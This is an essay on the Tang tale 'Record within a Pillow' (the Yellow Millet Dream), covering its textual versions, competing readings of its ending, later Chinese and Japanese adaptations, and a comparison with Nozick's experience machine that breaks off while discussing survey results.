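# The Yellow Millet Dream: Lu Sheng's lifetime inside a pillow and the experience machine

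## The story and its text

"Zhenzhong ji" (枕中記, "Record within a Pillow") is a short Chinese tale by Shen Jiji, a historian at the Tang court in the late eighth century. A Taoist at a roadside inn lends a discontented young man a pillow. The young man climbs inside it, marries well, becomes chief minister, loses everything twice and dies in his eighties. He then wakes at the inn, where the landlord's millet is still not cooked. Chinese writers have returned to the story for twelve centuries, mostly under the names Yellow Millet Dream (黃粱夢), after the grain, and Handan dream (邯鄲夢), after the town near the inn. The story raises the question of what a whole life is worth if it took place inside a pillow. The American philosopher Robert Nozick asked something similar in 1974 with his "experience machine", an imagined device that gives people any experiences they want while their bodies float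 in a tank.

### Shen Jiji and the ladder of office

Historians know little of Shen's life. Project Gutenberg's catalogue entry for *枕中記* gives his dates as 740? to 800?. His career depended on one patron, Yang Yan, a historian and tax reformer who became chancellor in 779. Yang recommended him for the history office, where Shen compiled court records and held the rank of Reminder, a junior post whose holder pointed out the emperor's mistakes. In 781 Emperor Dezong removed Yang and soon had him executed. Shen was demoted to a minor job in Chuzhou, in the hills of the south-east. He later returned to the capital and ended his career as a middling official in the Ministry of Rites. He may have written the tale soon after seeing Yang fall, but this is a guess because the tale is undated.

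Shen's first readers would have followed most of the plot through the tale's many job titles, which a modern reader may skim. The Tang state chose some of its officials by examination, and twenty or thirty men a year usually passed the most admired one, the *jinshi*. A graduate then "took off the coarse cloth" (釋褐), the set phrase for a first appointment. He could advance faster through a decree examination, which the emperor called specially and which serving officials could also sit. A promising man began by collating books in the palace library, served in a county near the capital, moved into the censorate (the office that investigated other officials) and drafted edicts. After that came the ministries and, for very few, the small group of chief ministers who governed with the emperor. Officials were posted to the far south as a punishment.

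Birth also mattered. Huang Zhiyu (黃至渝) explains in *沈既濟〈枕中記〉學習單*, a worksheet for a Taiwanese high school, that the Cui of Qinghe were one of the seven great families, with five surnames among them, at the top of Tang society.

### The talk at the inn

In the 2016 Project Gutenberg text of Shen's *枕中記*, the story is set in 719. Lü Weng (呂翁, "Old Man Lü"), a Taoist who has learned the arts of the immortals, stops at an inn on the Handan road, takes off his hat, loosens his belt and leans back on his bag. Lu Sheng (盧生, "Student Lu"), wearing a short coarse coat and riding a dark colt, stops there too on his way to his fields. The two share a mat and get on very well.

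After a while Lu Sheng looks down at his shabby clothes and sighs that a man of worth should be born so unlucky. Lü Weng is puzzled, because he sees no pain or illness in the young man, who was enjoying the conversation a moment ago. Lu Sheng answers that he is merely staying alive, and asks what *shi* (適) there is in that. Lü Weng asks, "If this is not *shi*, then what is?"

*Shi* means ease or contentment, the state of a person whom things suit. Lu Sheng has his definition ready. A gentleman should do great deeds and make a name, serve as a general on the frontier and a minister at court, eat from rows of bronze vessels, and pick the music he listens to. His clan should prosper and his household grow fat. Only after all that can he speak of *shi*. He once studied hard, he adds, and thought he could pick up the ribbons of high office whenever he liked; now he is in his prime and still working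 the land. (Huang's modern paraphrase has him fail the examinations repeatedly. Shen's Chinese mentions no failure at all.)

Lü Weng and Lu Sheng disagree about what the word means, not about how Lu Sheng feels. Lü Weng uses it for a condition that a man can already be in while sitting on a mat, healthy and in good company. Lu Sheng uses it to judge a career, which nobody can do until the career has happened, and the judgment depends on rank and family standing as much as on mood. Liu Kairong's study of Tang fiction, *唐代小説研究* (劉), takes Lu Sheng's speech as the ordinary outlook of the time, and nothing in the tale marks it as eccentric. Several Japanese scholars have based their readings of the whole story on this word.

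Shen uses the character 適 nine times in the tale, twice in unrelated senses ("going to" the fields, "reaching" one's prime) and seven times for ease. Lü Weng uses it again when Lu Sheng's eyes grow heavy and he hands over the pillow, promising that the pillow will bring the young man *rong shi* (榮適), "glory and ease", just as he wishes. The added *rong* makes this a promise of ease as Lu Sheng defines it. The character does not appear again until after he wakes from his life inside the pillow.

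### The life in the pillow

The landlord is steaming millet. The pillow is green porcelain with a hole at each end, an ordinary enough object, since Tang households used hollow ceramic pillows. Lu Sheng bends his head to it, sees the hole grow large and bright, and goes in bodily. He arrives at his own home, still himself, with the same name and family land. He will later remember the Handan road, but he never remembers the pillow.

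Within months Lu Sheng marries a beautiful, rich daughter of the Qinghe Cui. Itō Reiko (伊藤令子), in *唐代傳奇「枕中記」の〝夢〟と〝異界〟を巡る物語認識の変容*, an article on how readers' understanding of the tale changed, cites an earlier scholar's judgement that no better match existed at the time. His clothes and carriages improve daily, and the next year he passes the *jinshi* examination.

Lu Sheng then rises quickly. He starts as a collator in the palace library, becomes sheriff of Weinan county after a decree examination, and is then made investigating censor and later court diarist, with the added duty of drafting edicts. Itō calls this an extremely smooth ascent by the standards of real Tang officials. Three years later he leaves the capital to govern Tongzhou and then Shanzhou. He enjoys engineering, and in Shanzhou he has a canal of eighty *li* (about forty kilometres) dug, for which the grateful locals put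 up an inscription praising him. He moves to Bianzhou as inspector of the Henan circuit, and returns as governor of the capital district.

That same year Tibetan armies take the north-western prefectures of Guazhou and Shazhou, and the Chinese commander, Wang Junchuo, dies. The emperor wants a general, so he makes Lu Sheng vice censor-in-chief and military commissioner of Hexi, the corridor leading to Central Asia. Lu Sheng routs the enemy, takes seven thousand heads, opens nine hundred *li* of territory and builds three fortress towns. He gets a second inscription. Back at court he becomes vice minister of personnel, then minister of revenue and censor-in-chief. He has now been both scholar and general, as he wished.

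His popularity alarms the chief minister, who spreads rumours and gets him sent to the far south as prefect of Duanzhou. After three years the emperor recalls him as an attendant and soon makes him a chief minister. For more than ten years he runs the government with Xiao Song and Pei Guangting, sometimes seeing the emperor three times in a day, and people call him a worthy minister.

Then his colleagues accuse him of plotting with frontier generals, and officers come to his gate to arrest him. Terrified, he tells his wife that the family had five *qing* of good land back east, over twenty hectares, enough to keep off cold and hunger, and asks why he went looking for a salary. He wishes he could now put on the short coat and ride the dark colt along the Handan road. He draws a blade to cut his throat, but his wife stops him. Huang compares the speech to the last words of Li Si, which an educated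 Tang reader would have known. On the way to his execution in 208 BC, the Qin chief minister told his son he wished they could take their yellow dog out hunting hares once more.

The others in the case all die, but a palace eunuch vouches for Lu Sheng, and the court banishes him to Huanzhou, in what is now Vietnam. Some years later the emperor learns that the charge was false, brings him back as head of the Secretariat and makes him Duke of Yan. He has five able sons, all married into great families, and more than ten grandchildren. Shen counts two banishments, two terms in the highest offices and over fifty years of splendour. He adds that Lu Sheng was rather extravagant and very fond of pleasure, kept the finest singers and women in his rear apartments, and received more land, mansions and horses from the throne than anyone could count.

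In old age Lu Sheng asks repeatedly to retire, but the emperor refuses. When he falls ill, eunuchs carrying the emperor's good wishes crowd the road, and the best doctors come but cannot cure him. Shen then interrupts the story with two official documents.

The first is Lu Sheng's last memorial to the throne. He writes that he was a student from east of the mountains who enjoyed his fields and gardens. At the inn, he had complained about the fields. Good fortune, he says, gave him office beyond his merits, and he grew more afraid each day and did not notice old age coming. He is past eighty, has held the highest rank, and leaves with no achievement to repay the emperor's kindness. Much of this is the modesty that the form required, but he had once held a blade to his own throat, so the sentence about fear is hard to dismiss.

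The emperor replies warmly. He credits Lu Sheng with two dozen years of peace, sends the great eunuch Gao Lishi to his bedside, urges him to keep up the acupuncture and hopes for a recovery. Lu Sheng dies that evening.

Huang suggests that Shen gave the two documents so much room to show his command of official prose, citing the modern writer Lu Xun's remark that examination candidates used tales like this as a "brick for knocking on doors", to catch a patron's eye. Huang may be right, but Shen worked in the history office, where a dead minister's biography normally ended with copies of such documents.

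Lu Sheng stretches and wakes. He is lying in the inn with Lü Weng beside him, the millet is not done, and everything is as it was. He starts up: "Was it a dream?" Lü Weng gives neither a yes nor a no. "The *shi* of human life," he replies, "is also like this." The young man sits dejected for a long time. Then he thanks him. He now understands the ways of favour and disgrace, the turns of failure and success, the pattern of gain and loss, and what it is to live and die. His conclusion is the line on which later readings of the tale depend:

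> 此先生所以窒吾欲也。
>
> "This is how you, master, have checked my desires."

The verb 窒 means to stop up, and its pairing with "desire" comes from the *Book of Changes*. Lu Sheng says he would not dare refuse the lesson, bows twice with his head to the ground, and leaves.

### Two versions

No manuscript of Shen's survives. The tale comes down in two collections that the Song emperor Taizong ordered in the late tenth century. Yashiki (屋敷), in *『太平広記』明野竹斎鈔本について*, mentions one explanation for such projects, that Taizong had taken the succession from his elder brother's son and wanted to keep the educated class busy and friendly. The tale appears among the fables in the *Wenyuan yinghua* (文苑英華), an anthology of fine writing, and under extraordinary people rather than dreams in the *Taiping guangji* (太平廣記), a vast collection of stories.

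The Project Gutenberg text has the title and date of the *Wenyuan yinghua* version. Set beside the passages that Itō quotes from the *Taiping guangji*, it differs in these places:

| | *Wenyuan yinghua* version | *Taiping guangji* version |
|---|---|---|
| Title | "Record within a Pillow" (枕中記) | "Lü Weng" (呂翁) |
| Year of the meeting | Kaiyuan 7 (719) | Kaiyuan 19 (731) |
| Grain | *shu* (黍), broomcorn millet | *huangliang* (黃粱), yellow millet |
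| Pillow | green porcelain | porcelain, no colour given |
| Entry | he bends his head and sees the hole grow | he bends his head and, "in sleep" (寐中), sees the hole large and bright |
| Word for his death | *hong* (薨), used of great lords | *zu* (卒), a plainer word |

The *Wenyuan yinghua* probably gives the right title. Both Tang writers whom Itō quotes on the tale refer to it by the pillow, while the *Taiping guangji* often names stories in this category after the extraordinary person in them.

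Historical dates favour 719 over 731 as the year Lu Sheng lay down. The Tibetan capture of Guazhou and the death of Wang Junchuo are both historical events of 727. A man who lay down in 719, graduated in 720 and rose at Lu Sheng's pace would have been ready for high command at about that time. If he lay down in 731, the disaster that made his name was already four years old. This doesn't prove that 719 is the original reading, because a copyist could have corrected 731 to 719 as easily as miscopied 719 as 731.

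The grain makes no difference to the plot, but the story's famous name comes from the *Taiping guangji* wording. Huang's worksheet uses the other version and prints *shu* in the Chinese, but its paraphrase has yellow millet. The phrase "in sleep" does affect the plot. Lu Sheng is drowsy in both versions and asks in both whether he has been dreaming, but he is asleep before he goes through the hole only in the *Taiping guangji*.

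A single phrase like that is weak evidence for what Shen meant. According to Tominaga (富永), in *『太平広記』の諸本について*, the editors began the *Taiping guangji* in 977 and presented it in 978, and the emperor ordered the printing blocks in 981. By one account, the blocks then went into storage because critics thought scholars did not urgently need such a book. The oldest surviving printed edition dates from 1566, as Sano (佐野) records in *台湾大学蔵孫潜校本『太平広記』について*. A copyist could have added or dropped two characters during the nearly six hundred years before that edition.

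### Li Zhao's verdict

The earliest known comment on the tale, quoted by Itō, is from Li Zhao, an official who wrote a collection of Tang anecdotes, the *Tang guoshi bu*, in the early ninth century. Li Zhao classed the tale with the fables of Zhuangzi, the fourth-century BC Taoist thinker who made his points through invented stories and borrowed speakers. Li Zhao also paired it with a mock biography of a writing brush by his contemporary Han Yu, and said both pieces showed the talent of a good historian (良史才). According to the *New Tang History*, Yang Yan had used the same words when he recommended Shen for the history office.

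Li Zhao praised the story as good history, and Lu Sheng's life inside the pillow does read like an entry in a dynastic history. Itō observes that Shen records where Lu Sheng served and what happened to him there, but almost never describes what anything looked like.

It is also false in ways that Shen, a historian, must have intended. Xiao Song and Pei Guangting were real chief ministers, but they governed together for only about four years, until Pei died in 733. It was Xiao Song who took over the Hexi command after Wang Junchuo's death, so Shen has given Xiao's war to Lu Sheng. On either opening date, Lu Sheng's fifty years in office run well past 755, when the general An Lushan rebelled and broke the dynasty's power, but the dream has no rebellion. The emperor gives thanks for two dozen years of peace and sends Gao Lishi to the deathbed, though the real Gao Lishi had been dead for years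 by then.

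## What Lu Sheng learns, and how later writers changed the lesson

Lu Sheng leaves the inn without explaining how a long and mostly successful life could have curbed his desires. Readers have offered at least four explanations, and each has some support in the text.

### Four readings of the ending

According to Itō, most modern readers take the tale to mean that life is as fleeting as a dream. The uncooked millet is the obvious evidence for this reading. Lü Weng's answer also supports it, but how strongly depends on the version. In the *Wenyuan yinghua*, he says that the *shi* of human life is also like this, using the word the two men had been arguing about. The *Taiping guangji* drops that word and has him say that "the affairs of the human world are also like this" (人世之事,亦猶是矣), which covers everything people do and so suits the transience reading much better.

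The story is hard to read as a lesson about life's brevity because Lu Sheng's dream life is long. He lives past eighty and enjoys over fifty years of splendour, which are brief only compared with the time the landlord's millet takes to cook. When he lists what he now understands, he mentions favour and disgrace, failure and success, gain and loss, and life and death, but not how quickly any of it went. A Tang writer who wanted a moral about brevity could state it. In "The Maid with the Cherries" (櫻桃青衣), a failed candidate, also surnamed Lu, dozes off at a Buddhist lecture and dreams of a career without a single setback. In Itō's summary, he then feels how fleeting the world is and withdraws from it.

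In "What Did Lu Sheng Come to Know?" (盧生は何を知ったのか), Shimosada and Morimoto deny that transience is the tale's theme. According to Itō, they accept it as the theme of "The Governor of Nanke", a Tang story about a man's career among ants. Ozaki also starts from the word *shi* but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. He suggests that the tale treats both men's *shi* as fleeting, both the minister's glory and the ease on the mat. This reading accounts for the "also" in Lü Weng's reply, but it means Lü Weng undermines his own view that Lu Sheng was already well off.

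The tale can be read more bluntly as a warning against office, but the ending fits that reading poorly. Lu Sheng's colleagues slander him twice, and at his arrest he asks why he ever went looking for a salary. In his last memorial to the emperor, he writes that he grew more afraid each day. Yet he takes the next post the emperor offers, and then a dukedom. Shen could have stopped at the arrest to show that office ruins people, but he let Lu Sheng die in bed, with five successful sons and the emperor's doctors attending him.

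Perhaps Lu Sheng stops wanting these things because he has had them. Lü Weng promised him glory and ease as he wished, and he got every item in his own definition. On waking he says he knows it all *completely* (盡知之矣). This would explain why Lü Weng gives him a pillow instead of just arguing with him. Inside the pillow, however, having things never stops Lu Sheng from wanting them, and Shen emphasizes his extravagance and love of pleasure. The verb 窒 also gives this reading little support, since Shen could easily have chosen a word for satisfying a desire.

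The remaining possibility is that Lu Sheng could have been content at the inn. Lü Weng says so before the dream, when he asks what *shi* is if not this. Lu Sheng says nearly the same when the officers come for him. He longs for the short coat, the dark colt and the Handan road, which he had on the day he met Lü Weng, and he has them all again when he wakes. This reading makes the best sense of the argument about *shi*, but if it is right, Lu Sheng should be happier than Shen describes him. He sits dejected for a long time and never says that he likes his fields.

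### Who dreams, and what happens next

Later writers settled the question by changing the story.

| Version | Who sleeps | What the life contains | What ends it | What the sleeper does next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shen Jiji, 8th century | Lu Sheng, a discontented student | high office, two banishments | illness and death | gives thanks and leaves |
| Ma Zhiyuan, Yuan dynasty | Lü Dongbin, on his way to the examinations | command, a bribe, an unfaithful wife, exile | a killer with a sword | becomes a Taoist |
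| *Kantan*, by 1464 | Rosei (Lu Sheng), on his way to a sage | fifty years on a throne | the innkeeper's call that the millet is ready | goes home satisfied |
| Tang Xianzu, 1601 | Lu Sheng, a failed candidate | a bought degree, a canal, a war, exile, twenty years as chief minister | illness and death | sweeps up blossoms for the immortals |
| Pu Songling, around 1700 | Zeng, a new graduate | corrupt rule, hell, a second life as a concubine | execution | vanishes into the mountains |
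| Akutagawa, 1917 | Lu Sheng | as in Shen | death | says that he wants to live |

Ma Zhiyuan, a leading playwright of the Yuan dynasty (1271–1368), wrote *Yellow Millet Dream* with three collaborators. By then people identified Lü Weng with Lü Dongbin, one of the Eight Immortals of popular Taoism. In the play, Lü Dongbin is the one who needs the lesson. He is a young scholar on his way to the examinations, and an older immortal, Zhongli Quan, fails to talk him out of going.

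Lü Dongbin falls asleep at the inn and lives eighteen years in a dream. He marries a high official's daughter and takes command of an army, and he swears off wine when a farewell cup makes him spit blood. He accepts a bribe from the rebels to throw the campaign, then comes home and finds his wife with a lover. The court discovers the bribe and exiles him. A stranger kills his two children in the snow and comes at him with a sword, and Lü wakes.

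Wang Yawei (2018), in *全真道与马致远神仙道化剧的情节建构*, traces the plots of Ma's immortality plays to the Quanzhen school of Taoism. Quanzhen teachers told believers to give up wine, lust, wealth and anger, and to regard their wives and children as enemies in the form of kin. Lü Dongbin's dream takes him through that whole list. Shen's Lu Sheng has a loyal wife who stops him from cutting his throat, a consolation that Ma's dream removes. Lü Dongbin has no home worth returning to, so when he wakes he follows Zhongli Quan and in time becomes an immortal himself.

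The Japanese Noh play *Kantan* (the Japanese reading of Handan) is much gentler. Li Suyang (2024), in *「黄粱夢」と「南柯夢」*, gives 1464 as the date of its oldest recorded performance and says that scholars still dispute who wrote it. The English translator Arthur Waley took it to be by Zeami, the most famous of Noh playwrights. In his introduction, which Sacred Texts reproduces, Waley points out that the play has no sage and that Rosei becomes emperor at once, which gives the actors an excuse for court dances. (Waley also credits the original tale to the statesman Li Bi. The attribution is an old one; Tang Xianzu mentions it too, and says that nobody can know.)

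Rosei, the hero of the Noh play *Kantan*, has no wish for a career. In Hinoki Shoten's *Summary and Highlights of Noh Kantan*, he has been living aimlessly and is travelling to see a holy man, hoping to give his life some meaning. The innkeeper's pillow came from a monk, and whoever sleeps on it has a dream that leads to enlightenment. In his dream Rosei reigns for fifty years, then the seasons start to run together and he wakes. He decides that the pillow was the teacher he was looking for and goes home without visiting the holy man. *Kantan* is the version that best fits the transience reading, but Rosei was already looking for a religious teaching before he had the dream.

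### Tang Xianzu's *Handan ji*

Tang Xianzu (1550–1616), the best-known playwright of the Ming dynasty, had more personal reasons for rewriting the story. He failed the metropolitan examination several times, by the usual account because he refused to befriend the sons of the chief grand secretary, Zhang Juzheng. The sons passed near the top of the list. Tang passed in 1583, the year after Zhang died. In 1591 he sent a memorial criticising the government to the emperor, who demoted him to a clerk's post in Xuwen, on the far southern coast. Huang Xinyu (2009), in an article on Tang's late plays, treats that failure as the turning point of his life. She argues that because drama counted as a minor form, it let him say things he could not say as a disgraced official.

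Tang gave up his last post in 1598 and finished *Handan ji* (邯鄲記, "Record of Handan") in 1601, according to Huang's study of *Nanke ji*, the play Tang had written the year before. The hero of *Nanke ji* dreams of governing a district in an ant kingdom and, as The World of Chinese's *Dreams of Tang Xianzu, the Shakespeare of the East* (2025) retells it, wakes and turns to Buddhism. Struve (2019) argues in *The Dreaming Mind and the End of the Ming World* that Chinese intellectuals produced more writing and art about dreams in this period, from the mid-sixteenth century to the end of the seventeenth, than at any other time. She connects this partly with a government so dysfunctional that men who would once have sought office turned to private matters.

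The Theatre Times finds significance in the title's use of "record" instead of "dream", as if Tang were claiming that the story was true. This argument is weak because plays of this kind very often had titles ending in *ji* ("record"), and Tang calls the play *Handan meng ji*, "Record of the Handan Dream", in his own preface.

As Samurai Archives' *The Dream of Handan* describes it, the dream career in Tang's play is broadly similar to the one in Shen's story, with a degree, a marriage, slander, a death sentence, vindication and promotion. But Tang changed how each of these comes about. In the play, Lu Sheng climbs through the pillow into the grounds of a rich young woman, Miss Cui, who catches him trespassing. He marries her rather than go before the magistrate, and she tells him that her family has not had a son-in-law without office for seven generations. When he says that he always fails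 the examinations, she offers him the help of her relatives at court and of a "brother", by which she means money.

Lu Sheng comes first in the imperial examination after bribing everyone who matters except the examiner, Yuwen Rong, who had picked another man and never forgives him. Later, while drafting edicts, Lu Sheng slips a title for his wife in among the other papers, and the emperor approves them all. Yuwen exposes this small fraud and gets him sent to Shanzhou to dig the canal. Lu Sheng cracks the rock with fire, salt and vinegar, and the emperor comes to admire the result in a boat rowed by singing women. British Theatre Guide's *The Handan Dream* mentions that critics have at times read the play as an attack on bribery and corruption. They read it that way because of these scenes.

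The war is no more honourable. Shen's Lu Sheng wins by taking heads, while Tang's floats leaves down a river with writing on them that falsely accuses the best Tibetan minister of treason, so that the Tibetan king kills him. Yuwen then ruins Lu Sheng with the same charge, for which he needs a second signature from Lu Sheng's friend Xiao Song. Xiao usually signs with his courtesy name, Yizhong (一忠, "wholly loyal"), but this time he adds two small strokes to the first character, changing the name to "not loyal" (不忠), so that he can disown the document later. In *唱一個殘夢到黃粱*, Hua Wei finds similar wordplay throughout the play and thinks Tang meant it to break up fixed ways of thinking.

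Lu Sheng is already at the execution ground when his wife and sons win him a reprieve. The emperor banishes him to Hainan and puts his wife to work as a weaver. Wang Xiaoyan (2013), writing on Tang's own banishment to Xuwen, connects the play with an idea Tang formed there, that miasma and sickness can keep people alive (瘴病活人). When the emperor learns the truth, he has Yuwen killed, makes Lu Sheng chief minister for twenty years and gives him twenty-four female musicians. Lu Sheng tells himself that sleeping with them is a technique for prolonging life, but it kills him. On his deathbed he worries that the historians will leave out some of his achievements, and he tries to get a post for his youngest son.

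Lu Sheng wakes in a sweat, calling for his family. The millet still needs a little more cooking. Tang then adds an exchange that isn't in Shen's version. Lü Dongbin, who owns the pillow in Tang's version, tells Lu Sheng that his sons were the inn's chickens and dogs. Lu Sheng protests that he definitely had a wife, a Cui of Qinghe. Lü replies that she was the donkey he rode in on, and offers as proof that writing Lu (盧) beside "horse" (馬) makes "donkey" (驢). Lu Sheng asks where the emperor and all his ministers came from. Lü tells him that "deluded thoughts and a wandering soul" had made up the whole world.

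Lu Sheng concludes that family ties in waking life are no more real than those in the dream, and he goes with Lü to the island of the immortals. Lü has a practical reason for bringing him, which is that heaven needs someone to sweep up the fallen blossoms at its gate. Six other immortals question Lu Sheng in turn, each about one thing he had thought real: his grand marriage, the first place he bought in the examinations, the victories for which ordinary people died, his sufferings, his mansion and women, and the children for whom he was still begging favours as he died. Each immortal asks where these things are now and calls him a fool, and each time Lu Sheng agrees.

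*從「敘事程式」的觀點談「臨川四夢」收場的辯證與創發*, a study of Tang's last scenes, calls the ending light-hearted and notes that the characters repent and then make fun of themselves. Lu Sheng, broom in hand, says he is afraid that meeting the immortals may be a dream too. They reply that even if nobody can tell one from the other, the dream of wandering with immortals is the steadier of the two.

Tang raises this difficulty in his preface, where he asks what is left of being awake if we just say that everything is like a dream. He adds that nobody can tell dreaming from waking inside the hole of a pillow. Waking up therefore cannot show Lu Sheng that worldly success is empty unless he already has something to compare that success with. Tang uses the immortals as the comparison, though he then lets Lu Sheng doubt it. Hua shows that Tang also makes the comparison through food, contrasting the inn's wine and millet,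 and then the court's banquets, with the immortals' peach feast, which comes up at the beginning and end.

### Punishment, and a refusal

Pu Songling (1640–1715) wrote "A Sequel to the Yellow Millet Dream" (續黃粱) for his collection of strange tales. The dreamer, Zeng, has just passed his examinations when a fortune-teller at a temple promises him twenty years as prime minister. Zeng and his friends take shelter from the rain in the monks' quarters, where he jokingly hands out posts in his future government and then falls asleep.

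Unlike Lu Sheng, the able minister who suffers injustice in Shen's tale, Zeng is a bad minister who gets what he deserves. He promotes his cronies, destroys his enemies and forces a village family to sell him their daughter. Officials denounce him, the emperor exiles him, and bandits with a grudge cut off his head. In hell the judges add up the money he took, melt it and pour it down his throat. Pu remarks that in life Zeng had worried about having too little of it. Zeng is then reborn as a beggar's daughter, whose family sells her as a concubine. After a robber murders her husband, the court wrongly convicts her and condemns her to death by slicing, and Zeng wakes up screaming. An old monk asks him whether the prophecy has come true.

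Zeng gives up his ambitions and disappears into the mountains, much as Lü Dongbin does, but Pu objects to why Zeng wanted office, not to its impermanence. In his closing comment, Pu says that a man who is delighted to hear he will be prime minister is surely not looking forward to the hard work. He admits that the dream is false, but says that the daydream that caused it was false too, and that the gods have repaid one illusion with another.

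The Japanese writer Akutagawa Ryūnosuke kept Shen's plot but changed the last conversation. He published his very short story "Kōryōmu" (黄粱夢, "Yellow Millet Dream") in October 1917, as Xie Yinping's *芥川龍之介「黄粱夢」試論* records. Lü Weng gives the expected sermon, telling Lu Sheng that he has now tasted favour and disgrace, that life is hardly different from the dream he had, and that his attachment to it must have cooled. Lu Sheng listens impatiently and answers, "Because it is a dream, I want to live all the more," in the passage that Nagaishi quotes in *邯鄲の夢と現実*. He says this dream will end as the other one did, and until then he wants to live so fully that he can say he truly lived. Lü Weng scowls and says neither yes nor no.

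Critics have mostly sided with Lu Sheng. Xie cites one who reads the story as expressing Akutagawa's own proud resolve to reject an empty life, and another who contrasts it with *Kantan*, arguing that what decides a human life is death in the Noh play and life in Akutagawa's story. That contrast is a little unfair to the play's hero, Rosei, who goes home in good spirits. But Akutagawa did find a flaw in the old argument. His Lu Sheng accepts every fact that Lü Weng puts to him, including the comparison of life with a dream, and draws the opposite conclusion without contradicting himself.

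He can do this because a thing can end soon and still be worth having. Its brevity is a reason to give it up only if one also believes that only lasting things are worth wanting. Ma Zhiyuan could add that belief because his audience believed that immortals existed, and Tang's immortals offer Lu Sheng the same alternative, though he isn't sure of it. Pu needed the belief that heaven punishes the wicked. Akutagawa's Lu Sheng assumes that living fully is good however long it lasts, and the dream gives him no reason to think otherwise. In Shen's tale the extra premise is probably the one Lü Weng stated before he took out the pillow, that a healthy man in good company already has *shi*. Lu Sheng disagreed with it then, and when he wakes he never says he has changed his mind.

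## The pillow compared with Nozick's experience machine

Nozick also used an imagined device, the experience machine, to find out what people think is worth wanting, but he asked them to decide before trying it. In *The Experience Machine*, a few pages of his book *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick (1974) imagines users floating in a tank while neuropsychologists stimulate their brains through electrodes. The users would think and feel that they were writing a great novel or making a friend.

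Nozick asks whether you should plug into the machine for life. Users choose two years of experiences at a time from a large library. After each two years, they leave the tank for ten minutes or ten hours to choose the next set. While inside, they don't know they are in a tank and believe that everything is really happening. Nozick also sets aside two practical reasons for refusing. Other people can plug in too, so nobody has to stay out to look after them, and he tells readers to ignore the problem of who would service the machines.

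He expects readers to refuse, and gives three reasons why they would:

1. People want to do certain things, and not just have the experience of doing them.
2. People want to be a certain sort of person, and someone floating in a tank is an "indeterminate blob", neither brave nor kind nor witty. Nozick calls plugging in "a kind of suicide".
3. The machine limits people to a man-made world and cuts them off from any deeper reality.

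Nozick then imagines further machines to supply what the first one lacks. A transformation machine turns its users into whatever sort of people they would like to be, and a result machine produces in the world whatever results they would have produced. He thinks these are still not enough, because the machines would live people's lives for them.

In *The Examined Life* (1989), Nozick dropped the two-yearly breaks and put friendly beings from another galaxy in charge of the machine. The 1974 passage is mostly about what people want, whereas in 1989 he argues that a connection to reality matters whether or not people want it, and that they want it because it matters. His example is a contented man whose wife is unfaithful, whose children detest him and whose friends snicker at his art behind his back. Few people would wish such a life on their children. Nozick grants that a machine giving everyone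 the same illusion might be less objectionable, but he still objects to it.

Nozick also limits the question to entering the machine for the rest of one's life. He says a temporary stay might teach people something or change them in ways that help their actual lives afterwards. Lü Weng gives Lu Sheng something much like this temporary stay.

### The argument against hedonism

Philosophers mostly use the machine against hedonism about well-being, the view that only pleasure and pain make a life go well or badly for the person living it. Weijers and Nicholls (2018), in *Freebie Problem*, number the argument's main premises, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* explains its last step. Written out in full, it goes like this:

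1. If hedonism is true, the more pleasant of two lives is always better for the person who lives it.
2. The machine offers a more pleasant life than reality does.
3. Even when they set aside their duties to others, the vast majority of reasonable people prefer reality.
4. The best explanation is that reality matters to these people for its own sake.
5. The best explanation of that, in turn, is that contact with reality is good for a person in itself.
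6. So pleasure and pain are not the only things that make a life go well, and hedonism is false.

A stricter version of the argument draws its conclusion directly from what most people value. One objection, given in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that most people value wealth too, but that doesn't make it a mistake not to value it. The version above avoids this objection, but it fails if something else explains people's preference better. In *How to Use the Experience Machine*, Lin (2015) argues that the machine gives some reason to reject hedonism but doesn't rule it out.

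### The two devices

Nozick doesn't mention the tale. The Japanese essayist Nagaishi connects it with an experience machine, but only in one sentence. The detailed comparison below is this report's own, based on Shen's text and Nozick's.

| | Experience machine | Lü Weng's pillow |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the content | the user, from a library | Lü Weng, who has just heard what Lu Sheng wants |
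| Consent and knowledge | the user knows what is on offer and decides | Lu Sheng hears only a promise of glory and ease |
| Memory of the outside | the user forgets plugging in | Lu Sheng remembers his old life but not the pillow |
| Pain | as little as the user likes | two banishments, near-suicide, illness and death |
| Time outside | the rest of the user's life | less than it takes to cook millet |
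| Return | short breaks in 1974, none in 1989 | he wakes when he dies |
| What the operator wants | to provide the service | apparently, to change Lu Sheng's mind |

The pillow and the machine offer more similar experiences than the table suggests. The library of experiences in Nozick's 1989 version includes material from biographies, and the machine has an optional random device for people who want some uncertainty. A user with Lu Sheng's tastes could choose a career much like the one he dreamed.

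Consent is a bigger difference. Nozick describes the whole arrangement and asks readers to decide, whereas Lü Weng gives the sleepy Lu Sheng a pillow without telling him that he will be exiled twice and then wake up. Nozick's evidence is therefore people's reluctance to enter a life they can only imagine. Lu Sheng judges his life in the pillow after living it, including over fifty years in office. He ought to know much better than Nozick's readers what such a life is like, but he is hardly neutral, because he has just lost all of it and Lü Weng, who arranged it, is sitting beside him and telling him what it means.

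Lu Sheng also gives up almost nothing by using the pillow. He neglects nobody while he is inside it, and his fields are still there when he wakes, so the worry about abandoning one's real life does not apply. This makes the pillow a poor test of hedonism, because Nozick's case depends on people having to give up either pleasure or reality. Someone who cared a great deal about reality could use the pillow without losing any of their real life.

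A hedonist, on the other hand, might turn down the pillow, because the life Lu Sheng lives in it does not maximize pleasure. That life includes disgrace and near-suicide, so refusing it is no evidence that anything matters besides pleasure and pain.

The most important difference is that the tale casts doubt on whether the things Lu Sheng wanted were worth having, even for someone who really gets them. Nozick assumes that writing a great novel is worth wanting, and objects that users of his machine who want to write one only seem to do so. If Lu Sheng's trouble were of that kind, he could fix it by going to the capital and becoming a real minister. Instead, he says that Lü Weng has checked his desires, and Lü Weng's remark that the *shi* of human life is "also like this" applies to real ministers as much as to dreamed ones.

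Nozick comes close to this question at the end of the 1989 chapter, where he says people want "a life and a self that happiness is a fitting response to". Lü Weng thinks Lu Sheng had such a life before he lay down.

### What people choose when asked

Premises 3 and 4 are claims about what people prefer and why, so philosophers have tested them with surveys. Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, gave Nozick's scenario to 79 first-year students of marketing and philosophy, and 66 of them chose reality. That supports premise 3, but their reasons were often irrelevant. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, about a third of those who refused ignored part of the scenario, for instance by worrying that the machine might break. Another 9% objected to reality rather than the machine, saying that coming out every two years would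 be depressing.

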